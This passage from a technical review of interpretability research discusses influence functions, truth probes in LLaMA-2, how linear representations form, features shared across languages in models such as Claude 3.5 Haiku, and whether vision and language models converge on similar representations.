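Translation showed the same effect at every model size. For an English-to-Mandarin query at 52 billion parameters, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116. Reversing each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a transformer uses its lower layers to process words it has read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. These layers have separate parameters, so learning a fact in one set does not update the other.

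This limits what "more abstract" can mean here. A model that stored the fact as a relation between a person and an office should gain from either word order. The larger models depended much less on particular wording but still on the order in which the person and the office appeared.

### How reliable the influence estimates are

The derivation assumes that training reached the best parameters and that only one such setting exists. Neither is true of language models, and earlier researchers had found that influence estimates match real retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a substitute target, the parameters that result from training slightly on the new passage while penalising changes to the model's existing predictions and weights. On their 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with this target about as well as those of a much slower standard method.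 They did not test how well the substitute tracks real training, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

The results also depend heavily on the estimator. When they dropped the correction for $H$ and simply multiplied gradients together, the top passages at 810 million parameters had no noticeable relation to the query. The difference between small and large models may therefore be partly an artefact of the method. But such an artefact would have to favour large models, whereas the one known difference in treatment is an extra approximation that slightly lowered accuracy for the 52-billion-parameter model.

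Work in 2026 supports the trend but adds to the doubts. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines grammatical patterns in small GPT-2 models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For reflexives, as in "the girl hurt herself", where the pronoun has to match the right noun, influence functions picked out more of the related structures as scale increased. The researchers expect less change for patterns that a model can learn from a few fixed words, such as the rule that allows "there were many dogs" but not "there was every dog". They also found that facts are particularly hard to isolate and that interactions between training examples matter considerably, which complicates the use of a method that scores passages one at a time.

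*STRIDE* (2026) tests attribution methods more directly, by measuring how well they predict changes in a model's outputs across 256 subsets of the pretraining data. The predictions of one existing method, RDS, had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the actual changes at each of four model sizes from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The researchers say their own method does better than all earlier ones. The result for RDS does not necessarily apply to EK-FAC, but it is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of individual passages. The pattern across model sizes in Grosse and colleagues' results is more believable than the ranking of any one passage.

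### True, or only closely associated

Influence functions trace an answer back to the training text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, examined representations directly to test whether a model uses one representation of truth for very different statements. Earlier truth probes had generalized poorly, and some failed when a statement contained the word "not".

They wrote sets of simple statements, half true and half false. One set placed cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another translated Spanish words, and two compared numbers, with "larger than" in one and "smaller than" in the other. Other sets negated the statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

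Testing on negated statements guards against mistaking a probe that detects probable text for one that detects truth. For the plain city statements, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated at 0.85 with its truth. For the negated ones, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

To choose which vectors to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They replaced the activation vectors one at a time with those from the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and noted which swaps moved the model's output towards "TRUE". Swaps at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, had a strong effect, so they probed the vectors there.

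The three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, organised the number statements differently. At 7 billion parameters, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. At 13 billion, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions. A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, since it marks true statements in one set and false ones in the other. At 70 billion, the same direction separated true from false in both sets.

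Marks and Tegmark suggest that models in the middle of this range represent concepts at an intermediate level of abstraction, and their main example is close association. A feature for the association between "Beijing" and "China" would be active on both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false. The same sequence seemed to occur across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In its early layers, true and false city statements separated in the opposite direction to their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular, and finally they aligned. But nobody measured association itself. It is the researchers' interpretation of the geometry, and other features could produce the same pattern.

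Their main test was to train a probe on one set and apply it to the others. Probes generalized better in larger models. At 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on the two number sets were over 95% accurate on the unrelated Spanish translations. Adding opposite statements to the training set generally helped, as expected if the opposites stop the probe from relying on something like association.

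They also used probe directions to steer the models. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. A difference-in-means direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 at 13 billion parameters and 0.81 at 70 billion. A direction with no factual content, taken from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, scored 0.70 and 0.68. It did much worse at making the models label true statements false, scoring 0.54 and 0.27 against the truth direction's 0.97 and 0.95. The truth direction therefore captures something that the likelihood direction doesn't, but getting a model to label false statements true is weak evidence on its own that a vector represents truth.

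Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as being "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Safety training meant to target truth could also target either of these instead. Marks and Tegmark also studied only one family of models.

### How a concept's direction becomes consistent

The opposite, perpendicular and aligned stages can be read as cosines of −1, 0 and 1 between a concept's direction in one context and its direction in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this cosine "abstraction" and derive how it changes during training. Their term is narrower than "abstract feature" because it concerns only whether a direction stays the same across contexts.

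In their model problem, objects are square or circular ($s = \pm1$) and red or blue ($c = \pm1$). The network's average representation of each kind of object is, apart from a constant,

$$\mu(s,c) = s\,a + c\,b + sc\,d$$

with $a$, $b$ and $d$ perpendicular. The shape direction is $2(a+d)$ among red objects and $2(a-d)$ among blue ones, so the cosine between them is

$$\alpha = \frac{|a|^2-|d|^2}{|a|^2+|d|^2} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{|d|^2}{|a|^2}$$

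The same analysis applies with truth in place of shape, and whether the statement contains "not" in place of colour. Then $a$ is the truth direction and $d$ is the direction for close association, which agrees with truth in plain statements and disagrees in negated ones. If association is stronger than truth, the directions separating true from false in plain and negated statements are more than 90 degrees apart. They are perpendicular when the strengths are equal, and become more aligned as truth grows stronger than association.

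The cosine $\alpha$ determines how well a probe transfers. Yang and colleagues show that when a shape probe trained on red objects is tested on blue ones, its error rate is roughly $\Phi(-\alpha\lVert u\rVert/2\sigma)$, where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, $\sigma$ is the spread along the probe, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the distance is four times the spread, the error rate is about 2% at $\alpha = 1$, 16% at 0.5, 50% at 0 and 98% at −1.

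For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, they solve the training process exactly. Each part $m$ of the representation has a strength $\lambda_m$ (for shape, proportional to $|a|^2$) that grows as

$$\dot\lambda_m = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda_m\,\lambda_m^{x}\lambda_m^{y}}{(1+\gamma\lambda_m)^2}$$

Here $\lambda_m^x$ and $\lambda_m^y$ are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and in the training targets, and $\gamma$ is a constant.

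1. While $\lambda_m$ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and growth is exponential. If shape is stronger than the interaction $d$ in the data, it races ahead and $\alpha$ climbs towards 1.
2. Once $\lambda_m$ is large, the equation reduces to $\dot\lambda_m \approx 2\lambda_m^x\lambda_m^y/(\gamma\lambda_m)$. Each strength now grows only as the square root of time, and the interaction catches up somewhat.
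3. The ratio of strengths settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the ratios in the inputs and targets, so

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If shape and interaction are equally strong in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the final cosine is 0.67. Perfectly clean inputs or targets would bring it to 1. Starting with smaller weights lengthens the exponential phase, so the cosine can stay close to 1 for a long time before falling. How consistent a concept looks therefore depends partly on when training stops.

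Depth helps under one condition. With $L$ hidden layers, the final layer ends at

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\infty = \frac{\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + L\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y}{L+1}$$

where $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the cosines in the raw inputs and targets. If these are 0 and 0.9, one hidden layer gives 0.63 and nine give 0.87. If the targets are less consistent than the inputs, extra layers make things worse. Larger language models usually have more layers, which may be part of the reason why LLaMA-2's truth directions aligned with size. But the theory covers depth and not the number of parameters, and Yang and colleagues note that next-word prediction has noisier targets than the hand-made labels that favour consistency.

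Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide two-layer networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity never increase a positive $\alpha$ and generally reduce it. With ReLU, the inputs matter more than the targets, and even perfectly clean targets no longer guarantee a cosine of 1.

They tested the prediction about nonlinearities on two recent models by removing the nonlinear function from the perceptron layer just before the activations they measured. In DINOv3, an image model, this improved or preserved the consistency of shape at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation, using 80 word pairs for each. Consistency rose for all 18. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

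## Features shared between languages

To support the claim that larger models share more of their features across languages, researchers have to find the same feature active in several languages, then show that such sharing is more common in larger models. The most detailed example of the first step comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The antonym circuit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese, and traced how it reached the answer. To do this, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the sparse autoencoder takes the vector entering a perceptron layer and uses a few active features to predict what that layer and later ones will add to the residual stream, rather than to rebuild the vector itself.

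The researchers replaced the perceptrons with the transcoder so they could calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. They dropped the weak links and grouped features of similar meaning by hand to make a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the replacement network, they then tested its main predictions by changing features in Haiku itself.

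The graphs for the three languages have the same overall structure. On the word "small", "petit" or "小", features for small size activate. At the final token, where Haiku predicts the next word, features for antonyms activate. Together these activate features that favour words for "large". Other features track the language, including one that is active on opening quotation marks in French text. In French, these features favour "grand" over "big".

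The computation therefore has three parts: an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. Lindsey and colleagues swapped each one separately:

| Part | Location | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, final token | Synonym features for antonym features | A synonym of "small" in each language |
| Operand | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Heat features for size features | An antonym of "hot" in each language |
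| Output language | First few layers, final token | One language's detection features for another's | The answer in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they changed the French and Chinese answers in the expected way. This is good evidence that the same features can drive the computation in all three languages. Their effect at ordinary strength is less certain, because the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their natural activation. The answer switched at about four times the natural level, a threshold that was similar in all three languages.

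The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. So the features that matter most to the answer vary quite a lot between languages. The figure of 20 out of 27 doesn't measure how many of Haiku's features are shared in general, because the researchers had already picked these groups out as multilingual.

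The antonym features seem to affect the "large" features by changing which tokens the attention layers draw on, an important link that the method misses because the transcoder does not explain attention. The researchers also say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the antonym circuit is one of these successes.

### Overlap between translations

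A broader test is to count how many features are active on both a text and its translation. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in the two versions at one layer, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

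Suppose 400 features are active on an English paragraph and 380 on its French translation, with 260 in common. Then 400 + 380 − 260 = 520 features are active on at least one of them, and the overlap is 260/520 = 0.50. Some features would be active on almost any two paragraphs, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph also has 380 active features but only 90 in common with the English one, the overlap is 90/690, or 0.13. The gap between 0.50 and 0.13 comes from shared meaning.

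In Haiku, the overlap in features between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet. According to Anthropic, Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

Comparing two models can show a difference but not a trend, and these two differ in capability as well as size. Each model also needs its own feature dictionary. If the smaller model's dictionary were worse at picking out general concepts, the measured overlap would be lower even if the model shared just as many features between languages.

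Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text, which also complicates the measure. The rise could be an artefact of features activating by accident. Suppose every feature had a 0.1% chance of doing so on any token. In a text of $n$ tokens, a given feature would be active with probability $q = 1 - 0.999^n$, and two unrelated texts would have an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.025 for 50 tokens and 0.25 for 500. Alternatively, the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that representation might be more similar across languages.

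To separate these explanations, the researchers compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. First and last sentences are about the same length, so accidental activations should affect both equally. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first ones, but in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Both results fit the idea that context makes representations more specific to the meaning. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as a colleague's preliminary results. Still, these findings mean that overlap figures from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

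### Grammar

Meaning is the easiest thing for languages to share, because translations are meant to have the same meaning, whereas grammar varies more. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. It uses two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

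The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's middle layer, along with a separate probe for each concept in each language. They estimated which autoencoder features had the largest effect on each probe's answer and compared the top 32 between languages. Two languages shared up to about 21 of these features, which is 50% of all the features on either list. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

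They also removed features to see whether the probes depended on the shared ones. Removing every feature that appeared in the top lists of at least two languages cut the Llama-3 probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter cut it to 64%. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small set of features.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the autoencoders on mostly English text, which may bias the results. These autoencoders may have few features for a distinction found only in Finnish, for example, which would make the features they do have look more widely shared. The researchers checked that the autoencoders also reconstructed activations on other languages well, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

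Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, show that sharing depends on what the languages require. They studied verb endings, as in "I speak" and "she speaks", in 29 languages and six open models. Their method works on attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the verb form after one pronoun, such as "he", and save the output of every attention head.
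2. Run it again with a different pronoun, such as "I".
3. In the second run, replace one head's output with the saved one and measure how far the model's prediction moves towards the "he" form.
4. Repeat this for every head to get a map of which heads matter, and correlate the maps for different languages.

Among the 24 languages in which verbs change with the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, but individual pairs varied widely. A second, broader measure also covered Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs do not change in this way. Their maps were much less similar to those of the other 24. English verbs add an ending only after "he", "she" or "it", and in all six models the English map was closer to those of the conjugating languages after those pronouns than elsewhere. A model can therefore share a mechanism between English and Spanish for one verb form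 but not for another.

The results come from a fixed sentence template and only from prompts that the models answered correctly. They cover attention heads but not multilayer perceptrons.

### Whether models work in English

The features a model shares between French and Chinese might still be English ones, in which case the model would translate into English, work out the answer there and translate back. Researchers disagree about this. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study by Schut and colleagues, which found that models favour English representations, and one by Wendler and colleagues as evidence for representations that are multilingual but closest to English.

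Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens. A model's final step converts a vector $h$ into next-token probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(O h)$, where the table $O$ has one row per token. The logit lens applies this step to the vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens that vector is closest to.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, ran Llama-3 on the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese texts from Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored above chance. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation scored higher than the Chinese word. Other dominant languages had the same effect. In Baichuan-2, whose training text is mostly Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. BLOOM has a fairly balanced mix of training languages, and no language clearly dominated its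 middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that a model converts its inputs into one shared space in which similar meanings lie close together, processes them there, and then converts the result into the required form. They named the hypothesis after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. They tested the idea more directly by comparing the vectors for 5,260 Chinese sentences and their English translations. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences in all four models, especially in the middle layers. This held for BLOOM too, so a model can share representations between languages without those representations resembling any particular language.

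Wu and colleagues found something similar for arithmetic. In Llama-3, the vector for "5+3" was closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to the vectors for sums with different answers. The two expressions have the same answer but share no words or digits. They also extend the hypothesis to code, images and sound.

The logit lens cannot settle the dispute by itself, because it can only output tokens from the vocabulary. A feature for largeness that is shared between languages will still be closest to some token. If most of the training text is in English, that token will probably be "large", whether or not the computation involves anything specific to English.

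The antonym circuit in Haiku supports this reading. Its multilingual features for largeness have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on additional features, such as one for "large" in French. English quotation marks promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output.

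Changing the training data is a more direct test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 90% and 20% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

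Among texts that activate the feature, $p_l$ is the share in language $l$. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, which have about 178 million parameters, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This pattern held at every proportion of English, and also in a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. So models can develop shared middle layers without English or any other dominant language. But Haiku is much larger than these models, and the result doesn't rule out that a large model trained mostly on English relies heavily on it.

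Brinkmann and colleagues suggested that mostly English training might even help a model share concepts between languages, because it could form good abstractions in one language before extending them to others. They thought a balanced mix might leave it with separate concepts that never merge. In Harrasse and colleagues' experiments, models formed shared middle layers with both kinds of training data.

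A model with shared middle layers can still perform better in some languages than others. Harrasse and colleagues traced weaker results outside English partly to the steps before and after the shared layers. Arabic words often reached the model in small fragments, and layers up to the third used their capacity to reassemble them. Late features that produce words in particular languages were also weaker.

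### Whether sharing grows with size

The largest set of comparisons between model sizes concerns behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 open models for 2,619 facts, such as the capital of France, in 17 languages. For each of the 136 language pairs, they counted the facts that each model got right in both languages. The table lists their results by model size.

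| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Right in both languages | Right in a given language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1, 4, 12 | 0.35, 0.54, 0.64 | 0.51, 0.66, 0.73 |
| Llama | 1, 3, 8 | 0.38, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.65, 0.71 |
| Qwen | 1.7, 4, 8 | 0.32, 0.45, 0.52 | 0.48, 0.59, 0.65 |
| OLMo | 1, 7, 13 | 0.12, 0.20, 0.24 | 0.27, 0.38, 0.43 |

Consistency rises with size in every family, but larger models also know more facts, which alone would produce most of the rise. If Gemma's knowledge in one language were independent of its knowledge in another, it would get a fact right in both with probability of about $0.51^2 = 0.26$ at 1 billion parameters and $0.73^2 = 0.53$ at 12 billion. The actual figures are 0.09 and 0.11 higher, so the excess over chance hardly changes with size. Even this excess doesn't require shared features, because a famous fact is likely to appear in the training text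 of many languages.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more informative about what changes with size. They added the English name of the subject to each question, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". They measured consistency here as the number of facts a model got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in at least one. The hint raised Gemma's consistency by 17% at 1 billion parameters but by only 6% at 12 billion, which suggests that the larger model was already better at connecting the Japanese name to what it knew. In OLMo, whose training text is mostly English, the benefit grew with size, from 5% to 44%. The larger OLMo models seem to know many facts that they cannot recall when asked in other languages. If so, size helps connect languages only when the training data contains enough text in them.

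There is less evidence about the features themselves. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's release of sparse autoencoders for its own models, compares the features most specific to toxic text across 13 languages. The overlap was somewhat stronger and more stable in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. As with Haiku, the comparison covers two models, and their dictionaries differed in size, with about 64,000 features for the larger model and 32,000 for the smaller. A larger dictionary might reduce the overlap by splitting a general feature into several narrower ones, or increase it by picking up general features that the smaller dictionary missed. It isn't possible to tell how much of the difference comes from the models without dictionaries of several sizes for each.

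Gidi and colleagues repeated their verb experiment on 12 models, including five sizes of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and found no steady relationship between size and similarity across languages. Similarity rose with size in some families and levelled off or changed little in others. Models that were better at the task did not reliably show more similarity either. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Lim, Aji and Cohn in which larger models were better at cross-lingual tasks, but their internal vectors for different languages were more likely to move away from the shared space.

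These findings don't necessarily conflict. The Claude and Qwen comparisons count features, while Gidi and colleagues compare the positions of attention heads that carry out one grammatical task. A larger model could use more general concepts and still rely on different heads for verb endings in Polish and Hindi. But the case for more sharing in larger models rests mainly on the two feature comparisons, since most of the rise in factual consistency can be explained without more sharing.

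The rise and fall across layers may also require a minimum model size. Harrasse and colleagues found similar scores at every layer of a model with 4 layers and about 69 million parameters. They attribute this to the model's depth, but it was also trained on translated short stories instead of web text, so either could be the cause.

### How much training a language gets

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from the effect of size by studying one model at 26 points during pretraining. The model was EuroLLM-1.7B, an open model trained mainly on European languages. They first had it translate a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages and averaged its activations on that word, which should cancel out whatever is specific to one language. Then they had the model translate "skirt" from Estonian into French and overwrote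 its activations with the average. If the model answers "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must carry the concept in a form the model can use to produce French, even though it came from other languages.

For most pairs of languages, this worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, from early in pretraining. How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the training data, which was about 6% each for French and Spanish and about 1% each for Estonian and Finnish. The model largely failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which were not in the data. It translated Cantonese fairly well even though Cantonese was also missing, probably because it is similar to Mandarin.

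Some of the apparent gains from overwriting activations were not improvements in translation. For instance, the French word "femme" can mean "woman" or "wife", but the test accepted only "wife". Inserting an averaged concept can push the model towards the expected sense of such a word, or stop it from copying a French word like "coin" ("corner"). Körner and colleagues found these cases by checking the answers by hand. An automatic score would have counted them as better translation.

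Gidi and colleagues found a similar trend in BLOOM. In eight copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter version, saved between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps, verb circuits tended to become more similar across languages as training continued. The number of parameters stayed the same, so when a larger model has also been trained on more text than a smaller one, it is easy to mistake an effect of longer training for an effect of size.

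## Do vision and language models converge?

A multilingual model processes a French sentence and its English translation with the same parameters, so some overlap between their representations is unsurprising. An image model and a language model share no parameters, and one may have trained only on images and the other only on text. If they still arrange their representations of the same things in the same way, the arrangement probably comes from the world that both images and text describe.

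Huh and colleagues make the bolder claim that networks with different objectives, training data and media are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, a representation of which events happen in the world and how likely they are to happen together. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and Huh and colleagues expect larger models with more data to recover more of the reality behind them.

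Models could resemble each other without representing the world accurately, for example if they all picked up the same bias from photographs on the web. Huh and colleagues call mere resemblance among good models the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Similarity scores can test for resemblance but can't show that the shared representation represents reality accurately.

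### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. Their main experiment compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They measured similarity with the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, with $k = 10$, and reported the score for the best-matching pair of layers.

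Language models that were better at predicting 4 million tokens of web text had neighbour lists that overlapped more with those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also overlapped more with language models. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures together with their captions, overlapped more with them than the other image models did, as expected. Its overlap fell after further training to sort photographs into categories.

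The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that some gap between vision and language models is to be expected, because pictures and text don't carry the same information. A photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse. The paper suggests that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can be. To test this, it used a language model to summarise very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment with the image models.

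### Recalibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Better language models are usually wider and deeper too, which inflates some similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 image models (204 pairs) and calibrated each score by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions. They then checked how strongly each score still correlated with the language model's quality.

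For CKA, the correlation with language-model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so the trend shrank a lot but did not vanish. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances, and found no alignment after calibration. Better models seem to agree more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. For example, two models could both place "cello" and "viola" next to "violin", while only one places "viola" much closer.

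Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It makes a weaker claim, that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named it after Aristotle, Plato's student, because he wrote about relations between things. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, since two models with identical geometry must have identical neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Gröger and colleagues say the cause of the difference between neighbours and distances remains unknown.

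### Larger pools and longer captions

Koepke and colleagues question whether even the neighbour evidence shows convergence. Their main reason is that overlap at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million. This drop was mostly absent for pairs of models that work in the same medium. At $k = 1$, overlap fell proportionally further, from 0.058 to 0.001.

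Nearest neighbours in the small pool were often poor matches. In OpenLLaMA-3B, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50 in the small pool and 0.76 in a pool of one million. When the pool included closer candidates, the two models had mostly different nearest neighbours. Many of the neighbours they still shared in large pools were near-duplicates, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

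Also, in a pool of one million with $k = 10$, better language models no longer had noticeably higher overlap with DINOv2. The trend returned when $k$ rose to 10,000 neighbours, or 1% of the pool, so the original trend seems to reflect agreement about broad groups of items.

Some of the mismatch comes from the test, though. The original experiment gives each picture exactly one caption, although a picture can have many valid captions and a caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used data with 11 generated captions per photograph, or 12 generated images per prompt. Overlap fell as they added captions or images, even when they counted any caption or image from the right source as a match. Here, a lower score can reflect how many versions of each item the data contains rather than a difference between the models.

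The experiment used the similarity between two image models as a ceiling for how much agreement is realistic between image and language models. The image models saw ImageNet photographs, and the language models read detailed machine-written captions of them. On CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions, image-language pairs reached 83–92% of the ceiling. On RSA, which ranks all pairs of items by similarity, they reached only 51–58%. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words. Language models agreed closely with each other at every caption length, so missing information in the captions probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

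Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. They describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual worlds of different species, such as the bat's world of echoes.

Their figures don't fit a simple split between coarse and fine, however. Image-language pairs reached 77–85% of the RSA ceiling within single ImageNet categories, where the comparisons are finest. They scored 0.79 when each category was averaged into a single point, against 0.94 for the weakest pair of image models. Both results are better than the 51–58% for all pairs of photographs together. Much of the mismatch may therefore concern where a photograph lies relative to photographs from other categories, such as whether a particular dog picture is closer to the wolves or to the sofas.

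### Newer language models

The hypothesis also predicts that language models will become more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, from the BLOOMZ family to recent releases. They fitted a line to the models in the original study and checked whether it predicted the newer ones. They counted a model as newer if it beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original models, on at least one benchmark.

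It did not on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the measure of fit, $R^2$, ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than the average, and a negative value means anything worse. Newer models had higher test scores, but their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. The fit was even worse for newer models without extra training after pretraining (−5.11 to −1.34), so the poor fit does not seem to come from that training raising test scores without changing the representations much.

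The line fit better when the researchers measured quality in ways closer to next-word prediction, with an $R^2$ of 0.30 on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, and 0.49 on Wikipedia text. Both results held only for neighbour overlap, not for calibrated CKA or RSA. Recent models also score close to the maximum on these tests, which leaves little room to detect a trend.

The experiment compared progressively better language models with only one family of image models, DINOv2. The overlap levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, which is good evidence that improving language models alone cannot extend the original trend. But DINOv2 itself may be limiting the overlap, and the study did not scale up both sides together, so better image models could still reveal a rising trend.

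### What counts as local

Gröger and Koepke report compatible numbers but draw different conclusions. Gröger and colleagues describe agreement on ten neighbours out of 1,024 as local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because ten neighbours make up 1% of the dataset. Koepke's group argues that the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that mostly disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap.

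Their CKA results can both be true because the two teams test different things. Gröger and colleagues test whether CKA rises with the quality of the language model, and find that the trend largely vanishes. Koepke and colleagues compare CKA with the score for a pair of image models, and find that it nearly reaches that ceiling. A score could be high for models of every size and still not rise.

Two papers from autumn 2026 try to settle the matter by separating choices that the earlier studies had combined. In September, You and colleagues argued that the difference between relations and distances matters more than the difference between local and global. They compared neighbour overlap with their spanning-tree score, which covers the whole dataset, with and without requiring distances to agree.

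When distances did not have to agree, both scores rose with model size after calibration, and they were almost perfectly correlated across the 204 pairs (0.968). Requiring distances to agree made both scores fall at about the same rate. At $\tau = 0.1$, where a 10% difference in a distance cuts its weight to about 0.39, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. At $\tau = 0.01$, less than 6% of either score remained. The scores also rose less steeply with model size as the requirement got stricter. You et al. conclude that relations converge both globally and locally, but that distances converge much less.

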